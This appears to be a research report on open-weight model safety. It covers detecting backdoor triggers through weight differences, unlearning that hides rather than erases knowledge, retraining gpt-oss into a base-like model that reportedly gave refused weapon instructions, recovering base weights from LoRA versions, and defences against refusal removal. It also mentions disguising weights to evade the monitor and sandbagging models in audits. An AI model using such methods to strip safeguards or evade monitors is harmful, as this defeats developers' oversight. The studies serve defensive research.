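All four weights changed by similar amounts, so the individual changes reveal little. Together, however, they mainly change the response to one input pattern. If the incoming activations are (1, 1), the output changes by (0.9, 0.9). If they are (1, -1), it changes by only (0.1, -0.1). The weight difference is the sum of a part with strength 0.9, which responds to the first pattern, and a part with strength 0.1, which responds to the second.

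Singular value decomposition splits any table into parts in this way and ranks them by strength. In this example, each part pushes the output in the same direction as the pattern it responds to, but in real tables the two directions usually differ. WeightWatch uses the output directions of the strongest parts.

These directions tend to match new behaviour because of how training changes weights. A training step on a single input adds one part, which responds to that input and corrects the output. Zhong and Raghunathan show that any number of steps on the same input still produces only one part. Real fine-tuning uses many examples, but those that share a feature, such as a trigger phrase followed by a harmful answer, should push the weights in similar ways and together produce a strong part. This is only an intuition, and the relevant part may not be the strongest. In one model, the direction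 that cleanly separated prompts with and without a trigger ranked twelfth in that model's table.

To monitor a model, WeightWatch measures how closely its activations align with each direction during ordinary conversations, and records the highest and lowest values. It flags any later conversation that falls outside the recorded range on at least one direction. False alarms become rarer as the tool processes more conversations. After 10,000 of them, the next ordinary conversation has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of setting a new high or low on a given direction. The chance of a false alarm across all the directions is larger but falls at the same rate.

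### Catching hidden triggers

Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on nine kinds of model with backdoors, all of which complied with harmful requests when a trigger was present. For eight of them, WeightWatch flagged 93 to 100 per cent of trigger uses the first time they appeared. It raised false alarms on fewer than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations.

For the ninth model, the tool flagged only 67 per cent of triggers, which the paper's headline range leaves out. This model had several triggers, including "2024" and "OpenAI", and the researchers suspect that these words appeared too often in the ordinary conversations used to set the tool's normal range. When they trained a similar model with rarer trigger words, the share of triggers flagged before the model began its answer rose from 27 to 53 per cent, but the share flagged by the end of the answer rose only from 67 to 70 per cent.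 Common words therefore explain few of the cases that the tool missed altogether.

In most of these tests, the "base" was the tuned model before someone added the backdoor, rather than a pretrained model. The exceptions were five models that other researchers had made from the pretrained Llama 2 7B, using reinforcement learning with poisoned human feedback. WeightWatch flagged at least 98.7 per cent of trigger uses in each of them. BEAT, another detector, which does not use a base model, caught 0.3 to 32 per cent when set to allow false alarms on 2 per cent of ordinary conversations.

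Splitting the difference into directions was important to this result. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried flagging prompts on which the total difference between the tuned and base models' activations was unusually large. This method caught between 12 and 97 per cent of trigger uses, depending on the model, but also flagged between 39 and 85 per cent of harmful requests without a trigger. The five models had learned to refuse harmful requests and to obey the trigger in the same training, and a single total cannot distinguish the activation changes produced by each.

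### Detecting questions about unlearned topics

WeightWatch can also detect when someone asks a model about a topic it has supposedly unlearned. The table shows results for three published models. The circuit breaker model matches this description less closely than the others, because its developers trained it to break off harmful answers rather than to forget a subject.

| Model | What training was meant to remove | Queries flagged (%) | False alarms (%) |
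|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | Harmful answers | 95.4 | 0.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, "Who's Harry Potter" | Knowledge of Harry Potter | 91.0 | 1.8 |
| Zephyr 7B with RMU | Hazardous biology and cybersecurity | 36.2 | 0.7 |

The tool did worst on the model that had unlearned dangerous knowledge, which is the case of most concern for misuse.

A method for finding backdoors also works on unlearning, perhaps because the two kinds of training have similar effects. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* that training a model to forget a topic teaches it to react to words from that topic with disrupted activations, much as backdoor training teaches it to react to a trigger. Even one such word in an otherwise harmless question can make an unlearned model misbehave. On this account, the model retains its knowledge of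 the topic but has learned to recognise the topic and respond badly, and that learned response leaves a trace in the weight difference.

Zhong and Raghunathan also used the directions to suppress the trained behaviour instead of flagging it. This recovered part of the hazardous knowledge in the Zephyr model and made the circuit breaker model comply with most harmful requests. It recovered little in the Harry Potter model, which mentioned the series again but named the wrong author. The researchers think training on false facts had changed that model more deeply.

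### Why knowledge can survive unlearning

Unlearned knowledge can be recovered because much unlearning changes how a model retrieves knowledge without erasing it. In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B Chat and OLMo 7B to forget ten well-known concepts each. They restored different parts of the original models to see which brought the knowledge back.

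Earlier research suggests that the fixed patterns added by feed-forward neurons store much of a model's factual knowledge. If unlearning had erased the knowledge by changing these patterns, restoring them should have helped recover it.

Restoring the patterns made almost no difference, whichever layers were chosen. It scored below 0.001 on a scale where 1 means that the model's predictions match the original's again. Restoring only the neurons' activations in the last two or three layers scored 0.8 or more, and restoring activations together with the outputs of attention components scored over 0.9.

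The high scores are the more informative result because they show that the unlearned model's own patterns could still produce the original predictions once the right neurons were active. But the restored activations came from the original model as it processed the same question, and by the last layers they may already have encoded the answer. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the patterns were intact than that the unlearned model could still find the answer on its own.

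Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, avoid this problem by patching in the opposite direction. They copy activations from the unlearned model into the original and measure how far the probability of the correct answer falls. If it hardly changes, the fact was still present in the copied activations. If it falls as far as it does with activations from a model that never learned the fact, unlearning has erased the fact. The resulting score runs from 0 (knowledge intact) to 1 (knowledge erased).

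The researchers tested the score on versions of Llama 3.2 1B, using facts about invented authors. It separated 30 models that had learned the facts from 30 that had not, with an accuracy of 0.971, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was also the most reliable of 20 measures overall, once they accounted for how stable each measure was when they compressed or retrained 150 unlearned models.

Scores for the eight unlearning methods varied widely. One method, which trained the model to reply "I don't know", scored 0.25. Two others scored 0.82 and 0.87, above the 0.77 threshold that best separated models with the facts from models without them, so unlearning is not always superficial. However, these models had learned the invented facts in a short round of fine-tuning, and knowledge absorbed throughout pretraining may be harder to erase.

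The depth of unlearning can also vary within a single model. In one model trained to reply "I don't know", facts behind yes-or-no questions scored 0.62 and all other kinds scored below 0.05. Lee, Kim and Jo suggest that "I don't know" works as a denial of a yes-or-no fact but is unrelated in meaning to a name or a book title.

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, taught Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B similar facts in five languages. When Qwen learned the facts in German and unlearned them in English, its score on questions in German fell only from 90 to 49. Unlearning acted mostly in the later layers, which turn a model's internal representation into words in a particular language. Xiang and colleagues recovered about 50 per cent of the unlearned knowledge in Qwen and 90 per cent in Gemma by using the shift in activations between the original and unlearned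 models.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation for such results, in which the part of a model that produces its output can stop expressing a fact while earlier layers still encode it. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) likewise classes most unlearning methods that work by further training as suppression of behaviour, and calls true forgetting an open challenge.

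*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) links this fragility to existing methods mostly changing the dominant directions in a model's activations, since retraining easily reverses those changes. The paper's own method targets weaker directions, and less knowledge returned after retraining. If developers adopt such methods, unlearning may become harder to detect with WeightWatch, which uses only the strongest directions of the weight difference.

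### When an attacker has the original model

Papers on unlearning differ in whether they assume an attacker has the original model. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) assumes the attacker can download the unlearned weights but not the earlier ones. *WARP* (2025), a defence, assumes the attacker has both and is trying to find out whether a particular text was removed. *WARP*'s assumption is more realistic for a model whose original weights were public, since a developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

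Access to a model's weights from both before and after unlearning can expose more than access to the original alone. *Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found that comparing the two versions helped recover removed text even when the developer had retrained the model without it. *TRACE* (2026) reconstructs removed text from both sets of weights and does not require knowing what the developer deleted.

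These attacks matter most for private data. If a developer makes a model unlearn one person's medical record and publishes the new weights beside the old ones, the difference between them can help an attacker identify that record. Filtering the record out of the data before pretraining would avoid this, because no earlier version of the model would contain it.

An attacker who has the original model can usually get dangerous knowledge by asking it. Zephyr 7B was already a capable assistant before unlearning, so recovering the knowledge from the unlearned version provided nothing new. Comparing weights could matter more if a developer published a base model that had the knowledge and an assistant that had unlearned it. Recovery might then combine the base model's knowledge with the assistant's ability to apply it, much as restoring 1 per cent of Llama's weights combined compliance with ability.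 The Zephyr experiment did not test this, because its comparison model was not a pretrained base.

### Auditing the training of released models

Zhong and Raghunathan also used WeightWatch to look for undisclosed emphases in the post-training of three widely used models: OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. This time they compared each tuned model with its pretrained base. They ran a million conversations through each tuned model and collected the ones that aligned most and least with each direction. GPT-5.1 then summarised what those conversations had in common.

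Directions related to mathematics made up 5.3 per cent of Llama's total, compared with 2.1 per cent of Qwen's and 1.5 per cent of OLMo's. Qwen had 26 directions related to emoji, while the others had one or two. Only Qwen had directions related to politics, some of them about Chinese ideology. All three models had at least one direction related to writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Zhong and Raghunathan believe that nobody had documented these emphases before.

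They checked some of the findings against the models' behaviour. On 50 prompts that suited emoji, Qwen used them in 50 per cent of its replies, OLMo in 26 per cent and Llama in 6 per cent. This confirms Qwen's preference, but OLMo used emoji more often than Llama despite having one emoji direction to Llama's two, so the number of directions did not predict the gap between them.

OLMo's public training data allowed a stricter check. About 0.1 per cent of its post-training examples concerned Midjourney, so the topic the tool had found was really in the data. But the tool found no political directions, although politics made up between 1.7 and 3.7 per cent of the examples. The researchers suggest that a model can be trained on data without its behaviour changing much. The summaries may also have missed some topics. For one direction in Llama, two of the ten conversations behind a summary concerned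 Chinese politics, including the one most strongly aligned with the direction. The short summary left politics out because the other eight were about unrelated subjects.

An audit of this kind finds only behaviour that occurs in the conversations it examines, so it will miss a hidden trigger that nobody uses in them. In monitoring, however, the tool can flag such a trigger the first time someone uses it.

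### Other tools that compare models

Several other tools compare activations or outputs instead of weights. Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, used sparse model diffing to predict the side effects of fine-tuning, such as a model getting worse at chemistry after unlearning dangerous biology. The method breaks the activations of the original and fine-tuned models into many narrow features and identifies the ones that fine-tuning strengthened or weakened. For three models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge, it was 92 to 98 per cent accurate at predicting which exam subjects they had become worse at. Random guessing was 47 per cent accurate.

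The method was less reliable on a model that became deceptive and harmful on many topics after training on insecure code. The paper gives the method's accuracy on that task as 50 per cent in one place and 68 per cent in another. Random guesses scored about 50 per cent.

The effects of narrow training are easier to read. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the activations of 33 narrowly trained models with those of their originals on the first few words of unrelated web text. An AI agent given these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) instead compared the outputs of the tuned and original models, and recovered implanted facts word for word without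 advance knowledge of the topic.

These successes may not carry over to ordinary post-training, which covers many subjects at once. *Narrow Finetuning* warns that its test models are unrealistically easy to read and that mixing ordinary text into the training data removes most of the trace.

In this harder setting, *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) outperformed the comparison of activations at every mixture tested, including one with twice as much ordinary text as special training text. The method looks for words that the tuned model consistently rates as more likely than the base model does, even in unrelated text. A model trained on documents about baking may give "cake" a higher score in text that doesn't mention food. On models with many hidden biases, a single pass found words related to more than a third of the biases.

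Finding a third is useful because such audits are difficult. Kocher and colleagues describe a contest in which teams looked for 52 hidden biases, and some failed after tens of hours of work. In another contest, auditors had to decide which of five models were deliberately underperforming, and they classified only one correctly.

### What auditors lose without the base model

The loss is clearest in the five Llama 2 models with poisoned feedback. With the base weights subtracted, the tool flagged nearly all trigger uses in all five models, with false alarms below 1 per cent. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied the same split to the tuned weights alone, they caught every trigger use in two models, but only 45 and 43 per cent in two others and 7 per cent in the fifth. False alarms rose to about 10 per cent, so the 7 per cent detection rate was no better than chance.

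The tuned weights contain everything the model learned in pretraining, and their strongest directions may have nothing to do with post-training. Subtracting the base weights removes most of this unrelated material.

Some audits do not require a pretrained base. In July 2025, Hugging Face hosted more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B. If a stranger adds a backdoor to a published chat model and uploads the result, an auditor can compare it with the original chat model. Withholding the base would mainly hinder checks on the developer's own post-training, for which the only suitable comparison is with the model from before that stage.

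Some of those checks could continue with less access. Kocher and colleagues' method needs only the scores that each model gives to possible next words, which a developer could provide through a hosted service without releasing the base weights. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports that having a language model compare two models' answers can rival more elaborate methods. Both approaches it tested found undocumented differences between two releases of Google's Gemini, whose weights are not public. But comparing answers can reveal only behaviour that the chosen questions bring out, and those questions will seldom include a well-hidden trigger.

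An audit can fail even with access to the base weights. Someone who knows how WeightWatch works could disguise a tuned model so that its weights no longer line up with the base model's. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that the resulting difference would be suspiciously large, but the auditor would know only that something was wrong, not what the model had learned.

The evidence of a benefit to auditors is also stronger for models that researchers deliberately compromised than for ordinary releases. In OLMo, Qwen and Llama, WeightWatch found training emphases such as emoji and mathematics, but no planted backdoor. A developer could preserve much of the benefit by giving selected auditors private access to the base model, although the developer would then decide who could check its work.

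## gpt-oss and models released without their base

Withholding a base model keeps its exact weights private but does not stop methods that need only the tuned model. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss as two tuned models, with 21 billion and 117 billion weights, and published no base model for either. Within two weeks, an outside researcher had retrained the smaller one to write free text much as a base model does. The retrained model imitates a base model but does not contain the weights that gpt-oss had before post-training.

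### What OpenAI released and what it said

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) describes the two models as the company's first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Both went through supervised fine-tuning and then a large amount of reinforcement learning, much like OpenAI's commercial model o4-mini. The announcement does not mention a base model or explain why one was not released. Caution about misuse may have played a part, but a company could also withhold a base model because competitors might build on it or because few customers want one.

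OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that once the weights are released, determined attackers could retrain the models to bypass refusals, and OpenAI could not add protections or revoke access. This warning concerns the tuned models. OpenAI's pre-release misuse tests also started from the tuned gpt-oss-120b, so they do not measure any risk that publishing the base would have added.

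At least one safeguard would have been in the base model as well. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological and other dangerous material out of the pretraining data, so the base model would lack whatever the filter removed. Unlearning during post-training would have been a stronger reason to withhold the base model, but the announcement doesn't mention any.

### Turning the tuned model back into a text predictor

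Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and a researcher at Meta, wanted gpt-oss-20b to write like a base model again. According to VentureBeat (2025), Morris first tried clever prompts, which did not work. He reasoned that if most of what the model learned in pretraining was still in its weights, a little retraining might be enough to restore its earlier way of writing. He retrained it on ordinary web text for four days, using eight data-centre chips.

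Morris, writing as jxm in *gpt-oss-20b-base*, reports training 60,162,048 weights, equal to 0.3 per cent of the model's total of about 21 billion. These were new weights in a small add-on, which Morris then merged into the original weights. Merging can alter every weight in the tables it touches, so more than 0.3 per cent of the model's weights may have changed. The figure is therefore not comparable with the 1 per cent of weights that Arora and colleagues restored in Llama.

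The model's behaviour changed greatly. When Morris gave it the question "What is the capital of France?", it produced more quiz questions, as base models often do. Given the first line of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", it completed the first verse almost correctly and then made up its own nonsense. VentureBeat reports that it also produced instructions the original would refuse to give, such as how to build a weapon.

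In another test, the model reproduced three of six book excerpts word for word. This is better evidence than the change in style that something learned in pretraining had re-emerged. A short training run on web text can teach a model to write like a web page, but it is unlikely to teach it passages from particular books, so the passages were probably already in the weights.

These tests were all brief and informal. Morris did not publish a refusal rate or standard benchmark scores for the model, so it is unclear how it compares with an abliterated gpt-oss.

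Traces of post-training also remained. The model can still reason through problems in OpenAI's own chat format, though less well than before. OpenAI taught gpt-oss to reason this way in post-training, so at least that part of the training survived. The model also sometimes still behaves like a polite chatbot when a prompt looks like a conversation between a human and an assistant, but this is weak evidence on its own, since many ordinary base models also refuse requests in such a format.

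Morris's method is an inefficient way to remove refusals. It took 768 chip-hours and left a worse assistant, whereas Arditi and colleagues estimated that abliterating a much larger model would cost less than $5. The compute Morris used is small only compared with pretraining. By OpenAI's figures, training gpt-oss-20b took a little over 200,000 chip-hours, and Morris produced a free-writing version with well under 1 per cent of that, on slightly newer chips.

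### Imitating a base model or recovering it

Several people objected to the name "base". On the technology forum Hacker News, one commenter argued that the retraining had removed the model's assumption that every text is a chat, but not what it had learned about the assistant character, so chat-like prompts would still tend to bring out the old responses. Another wrote that Morris had simply fine-tuned a model and given it the wrong name, and had not extracted anything.

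Morris agreed that he had not recovered the original weights. He claimed to have recovered the base model's "distribution with some error", meaning roughly the same probabilities for the next word.

Even this narrower claim is hard to check, because outsiders do not have OpenAI's real base model and cannot measure how closely the retrained model matches it. The retrained model's output may also resemble an average web page more than it resembles the output of OpenAI's base model, whose training data leaned towards science, coding and general knowledge.

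A fairer test would be to retrain a tuned model whose base is public and compare the result with that base. Morris told VentureBeat that he planned to try tuned models like Qwen's next. Qwen may be an easy case, though. *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model* (2026) gives an example where the base version of Qwen 3 8B answers a programming question in much the same format as a tuned model. If the base and tuned versions already write alike, a close match would be little evidence of how well the method worked on gpt-oss.

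Comparing weights requires recovering the actual base model, because a model that only imitates the base's behavior can have different weights. In the earlier example, a model's three weights were (2.0, 1.0, 0.5) before post-training and (2.1, 0.2, 0.5) afterwards. Suppose someone who has only the tuned model retrains it to behave like the base and ends up with (2.1, 0.2, 0.9). Subtracting these weights from the tuned model's gives (0, 0, -0.4), but the true difference is (0.1, -0.8, 0). The result shows a change in the third weight, which post-training left alone, and no change in the second, which post-training changed most.

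Subtracting Morris's model from gpt-oss-20b likewise gives Morris's add-on with its sign reversed. The result contains no record of what OpenAI changed, so an auditor could not use it to study OpenAI's post-training. Anyone trying to repeat the Llama experiment on gpt-oss would also have no base values to restore.

An accurate imitation of the base model could be more useful for methods that compare the words two models predict, as Kocher and colleagues do. But the comparison would also reflect whatever the imitation learned from Morris's web text, which nobody could reliably separate from the effects of OpenAI's training.

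### Recovering original weights from several tuned versions

Under some conditions, outsiders can recover a base model's original weights. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) describes a method that recovers them almost exactly by combining several tuned versions of the same model.

Their method works on models tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap and popular form of fine-tuning. The developer freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, which can change each table of weights in only a few independent ways. Developers often merge the add-on into the weights before publishing, and people had assumed that nobody could separate the two afterward.

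A simplified example shows why several versions help. Suppose three people start from (2.0, 1.0, 0.5) and each change one weight, giving (2.3, 1.0, 0.5), (2.0, 0.6, 0.5) and (2.0, 1.0, 0.9). At each position, two of the three versions have the same value, which is the original. With only one version, it would be impossible to tell which weight had changed. A real LoRA add-on changes all the weights in a table, but in so few independent ways that comparing enough versions reveals what they have in common.

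Horwitz and colleagues needed five versions each for an image classifier and the image generator Stable Diffusion. For the language model Mistral 7B, they used 12 versions that had gone through supervised fine-tuning and 8 that had gone on to preference training. With those 8, the typical squared error in the recovered weights was more than a trillion times smaller than for a single tuned version. Averaging the 8 versions reduced the error only about sevenfold. The method does better than averaging because it exploits the simplicity of each change.

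The Stable Diffusion result came from versions that outside users had posted on a public marketplace. The Mistral result is less realistic because the researchers made the tuned versions themselves. In 2024 they knew of no developer that had published several versions of a foundation model with LoRA safety tuning. They were concerned that developers might one day combine two existing practices, releasing a model in several versions and tuning it with LoRA.

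The method thus has three requirements:

- several tuned versions are public
- all of them started from the same hidden weights
- each differs from those weights only by a LoRA change

A single fully tuned release does not meet these conditions. Each number in the file is the sum of an original value and a change, and neither can be worked out from the sum alone. In the three-weight example, the tuned value of 0.2 could be 1.0 lowered by 0.8, or 0.1 raised by 0.1. Full fine-tuning can also change a table in many more independent ways than LoRA can, so even several fully tuned versions might not be enough. Horwitz and colleagues call this the "probably hardest case" and leave it to later research.

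The two sizes of gpt-oss cannot be treated as two versions of one model, because they have different numbers of layers (24 and 36) and their weights therefore do not correspond one to one.

Later fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss do not help recover the base model either, because they all started from the tuned model. According to Hugging Face's page for Morris's model, gpt-oss-20b has 125 fine-tuned versions, and OpenAI has fine-tuned gpt-oss itself to make its gpt-oss-safeguard models. Even if enough of these versions used LoRA, the method would reconstruct the weights they share, which are those of the published gpt-oss-20b that anyone can already download.

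A developer that wants to keep a base model private therefore needs to avoid publishing many LoRA versions made directly from it. Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defence once such versions are public, because the developer cannot withdraw them.

### What withholding the base prevents

By withholding the base model, OpenAI has probably kept the true difference between gpt-oss's base and tuned weights private. This likely gives little protection unless gpt-oss resists abliteration much better than Llama 3.1 8B does. In Llama, restoring base weights removed hardly any more refusals than abliteration, which needs only the tuned model. Nobody outside OpenAI can run the same comparison on gpt-oss.

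Withholding the base model also prevents people from post-training it themselves and leaving out the refusals. The loss is limited, because a base model is often a poor starting point. *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model* trained the base and tuned versions of Qwen 3 8B on the same programming examples. The base improved but remained 10.99 per cent behind the tuned model as Alibaba released it, and 17.67 per cent behind the tuned model that had been further trained with the paper's method.

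The paper concludes that going back to the base loses more than it gains, because the base lacks everything the developer taught in post-training. The comparison covers only one small model and one kind of task, and a well-funded team with its own training data could narrow the gap. But someone who wants a capable assistant without refusals will usually do better starting from the tuned model.

### Which developers publish base models

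OpenAI's choice is unusual among the best-known open-weight developers. Most of the others have published a base for at least one recent model.

| Family | Developer | A recent base model with public weights |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | V4 Pro, V4 Flash |
| Gemma | Google DeepMind | Gemma 4 31B |
| GLM | Z.ai | GLM-4.5 |
| Kimi | Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 |
| Mistral | Mistral AI | Ministral 3 8B |
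| OLMo | Ai2 | Olmo 3 |
| Qwen | Alibaba | Qwen3.5 9B |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | None |

Some developers release base versions of large models too. DeepSeek offers them for V4 Flash, with 284 billion weights, and V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2* collection includes a base model with a trillion weights and three tuned versions.

A developer may publish bases for only some models in a family. Alibaba published the base of Qwen 3 8B but not that of Qwen 3 32B. The GLM entry dates from 2025, so it does not show whether Z.ai has released bases for later models such as GLM-5.3. It is also unclear whether Moonshot AI has released a base for its newest generation, because *Kimi K3* describes a single agentic model with 2.8 trillion weights.

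Directories of open models can mislead readers about whether a base model was released. The European Open Source AI Index's *GPT OSS* entry marks the base weights as available, but the link leads to the tuned model. The index repeats the tuned model's details when it treats the distinction between base and tuned models as not applicable.

Demand for base models seems low. Moonshot's collection listed about 4,700 downloads for the Kimi K2 base model and 96,300 for the tuned version released with it. The gap supports the idea that a developer might not release a base model because few people want it, although the counts do not show who downloaded the base model or why.

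Even when a developer publishes both the base and tuned models, rounding may obscure how post-training changed the weights. DeepSeek distributes the V4 base models mainly in an 8-bit format and the tuned versions partly in a 4-bit one. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so subtracting one file from the other gives a mixture of post-training changes and rounding errors. OpenAI also stores most of gpt-oss's weights in a format of about 4 bits each. If it had published a base model in a more precise format, the comparison would have had the same problem.

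### Base models that are already public

A developer that stops publishing base models protects only its future models. People have already downloaded the earlier ones, and archives such as LibreAGI keep copies.

Researchers still rely on these older models. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026) studied how some components of a model seem to compensate when researchers disable others, comparing the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. The same components did this in the base models, so the behaviour came from pretraining rather than post-training. Researchers could not have learned this from the tuned models alone.

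An old base model helps in analyzing only the tuned models made from it, so a developer that pretrains a new model from scratch and withholds its base keeps the difference between the new base and tuned weights private. But developers sometimes release several tuned models from one round of pretraining. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* describes an official version of V4 Pro that replaces an earlier preview. If DeepSeek made both from the base it had already published, anyone could compare the new version with that base as soon as the new version came out.

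## Safeguards trained to survive tampering

Researchers have yet to demonstrate a safeguard that survives every common kind of tampering. Some defences make one kind much less effective, and a recent one protects well against abliteration. But researchers usually add these defences to the tuned model, so they don't cover the base model if the developer has published that too.

Claims of tamper resistance have also held up poorly. According to Casper and colleagues, papers that propose a defence often report that it withstands retraining on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers test such defences, the best last only several hundred training steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights). Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

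### Training against simulated tampering

Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse with its current weights, but does nothing to ensure that it would still refuse after someone changed them. One remedy is to simulate such changes during training. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes a defence that does this, called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance).

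At each stage, TAR retrains a temporary copy of the model on harmful examples for a few steps and measures how readily the copy gives harmful answers. It then adjusts the original weights so that a copy retrained in the same way would be more likely to refuse. A second objective keeps the model's behaviour on harmless text close to what it was. The aim is a model that can't easily be retrained to behave harmfully.

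SEAM, another defence, sets the model's weights so that changes that improve harmful answers also make ordinary answers worse. Someone who retrains the model to comply with harmful requests should then end up with a less capable model.

A third approach slows retraining without changing what the model does. Suppose a signal passes through two weights, both equal to 1. Replacing them with 100 and 0.01 gives the same output, because the product is still 1. But raising the second weight by 0.001 now changes the output by 0.1 instead of 0.001. Training has to take much smaller steps to avoid overshooting, and at some point the steps become too small to have any effect.

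Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, developed a defence of this kind and proved that it slows ordinary retraining. They also proved that someone who understands the defence can restore the normal training speed, with a larger model as the only drawback. This second proof applies to a broad class of defences that work by slowing training, so the researchers conclude that future defences will have to work differently.

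### Spreading refusal over more of the network

Abliteration succeeds when a model's refusals depend heavily on one direction, so another group of defences tries to make refusal depend on more than that. Labunets did this by varying how the refusals in the training examples begin. Extended-Refusal spreads refusal over more words in a reply. ReFAT removes the refusal direction during training and teaches the model to refuse without it. Kuo and colleagues' defence, ART, also simulates abliteration during training.

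Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, object that such training protects against only one estimate of the direction. Harmful and harmless requests still produce clearly different activations, so an attacker can make a new estimate from other requests or at another layer. Some newer attacks also remove several directions at once.

Other defences plant a false signal for the attacker to find. In DDO, for example, the attacker removes this decoy and leaves the real refusal mechanism in place.

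### Making harmful and harmless requests less separable

Abliteration estimates the refusal direction from the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. INSEP, which Brugere and colleagues developed at J.P. Morgan Chase, targets this difference by training the model so that activations for the two kinds of request overlap along that direction, while the model still refuses harmful requests.

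Separation is the squared gap between the two groups' averages, divided by the sum of their variances (how widely each group spreads). Suppose harmful requests average 6 along the direction and harmless ones 2, each with a variance of 1. The separation is 4² / 2, or 8. If training moves the averages to 4.2 and 3.8 without changing the variances, the separation falls to 0.4² / 2, or 0.08. Dividing by the variances prevents training from lowering the separation just by shrinking every activation. If the original activations shrank to a tenth of their size, the squared gap and the variances would both fall by a factor of 100, and the separation would still be 8.

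At each training step, INSEP picks the harmful and harmless requests that are currently easiest to tell apart. It adjusts a small add-on to the model so that the two kinds of request produce more similar activations. Because it picks new requests each time, training keeps targeting whatever separation remains.

INSEP also trains the model to reproduce its earlier refusals and its earlier answers to harmless requests. Otherwise, training could easily make harmful and harmless requests overlap by destroying the distinction between them, which would destroy refusal too. INSEP also trains the model to refuse even when a reply already opens with a compliant phrase. Refusal then has to depend on something other than the direction that abliteration removes.

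Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six other defences on eight tuned models with 1 to 14 billion weights. Four of their five attacks edited the weights to remove refusals, and the fifth started each reply with a compliant phrase. A separate model scored the harm in the replies from 0 to 1.

A broken model also scores low for harm, so the overall score multiplies three numbers: the share of harm avoided, the model's worst result on three tests of its replies, and the share of its MMLU score that it kept. The tests check whether replies are coherent, whether they answer the question, and how often the model accepts harmless requests. The table gives the results for Qwen 2.5 7B.

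| Defence | Approach | Harm after abliteration | Harm under the most effective attack | Replies that answer the question (%) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | Reduces separation | 0.05 | 0.17 | 99.5 | 0.86 |
| ART | Simulates abliteration | 0.16 | 0.60 | 96.6 | 0.61 |
| Booster | Resists harmful retraining | 0.43 | 0.77 | 98.4 | 0.55 |
| LAT | Trains with disturbed activations | 0.61 | 0.86 | 83.3 | 0.52 |
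| None | – | 0.80 | 0.85 | 98.7 | 0.47 |
| RR | Redirects harmful activations | 0.80 | 0.91 | 98.7 | 0.46 |
| AMRA | Disguises refusal activations | 0.04 | 0.12 | 52.7 | 0.42 |
| ReFAT | Trains without the refusal direction | 0.73 | 0.85 | 98.8 | 0.29 |

AMRA had the lowest harm scores in this comparison, but almost half of its replies did not answer the question. INSEP reduced harm nearly as much, with little loss of usefulness. The model with INSEP refused 6.4 per cent of harmless requests, up from 5.1 per cent without a defence, and its MMLU score did not fall.

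INSEP's overall score averaged 0.80 across the eight models, compared with 0.56 for the next best defence and 0.47 for the undefended models. INSEP scored highest on every model, although another defence beat it on Mistral 7B when only the most effective attack was counted. Each of the other six defences scored below the undefended model on at least two models. On six models, another defence reduced harm more than INSEP did, but only by making the model worse. LAT, for instance, reduced harm on Llama 3.2 1B to 0.003, but the model then refused 86 per cent of harmless requests.

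The comparison favours INSEP in one respect, because only INSEP included training against compliant openings. This makes little difference on Qwen 2.5 7B, where INSEP's average harm without that attack is 0.09 and ART's is 0.36. Tuning the other defences' settings improved their results by as much as 0.32 points, but the best of them still did worse than INSEP on that model.

The gaps in the tests are more serious. Brugere and colleagues did not test harmful retraining, which they treat as a separate threat, or an attacker who searches for a new direction designed to work on the defended model. Most of the attacks used requests much like those in INSEP's training data, although the defence also held when the attacker's requests came from an unrelated collection. They describe INSEP as making it harder to carry out attacks that depend on estimating a direction, but it does not make removing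 refusals impossible.

### Nine kinds of tampering

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and had from 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights. They included base models, tuned models and five versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist attack.

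Two of the nine kinds of tampering retrain a model on harmless data, to see whether ordinary customisation weakens refusals by accident. Six retrain it on harmful examples, and one alters the model's activations while it runs. The researchers tried 40 configurations for each combination of model and tampering. They scored the results with StrongREJECT, here on a scale from 0 to 1.

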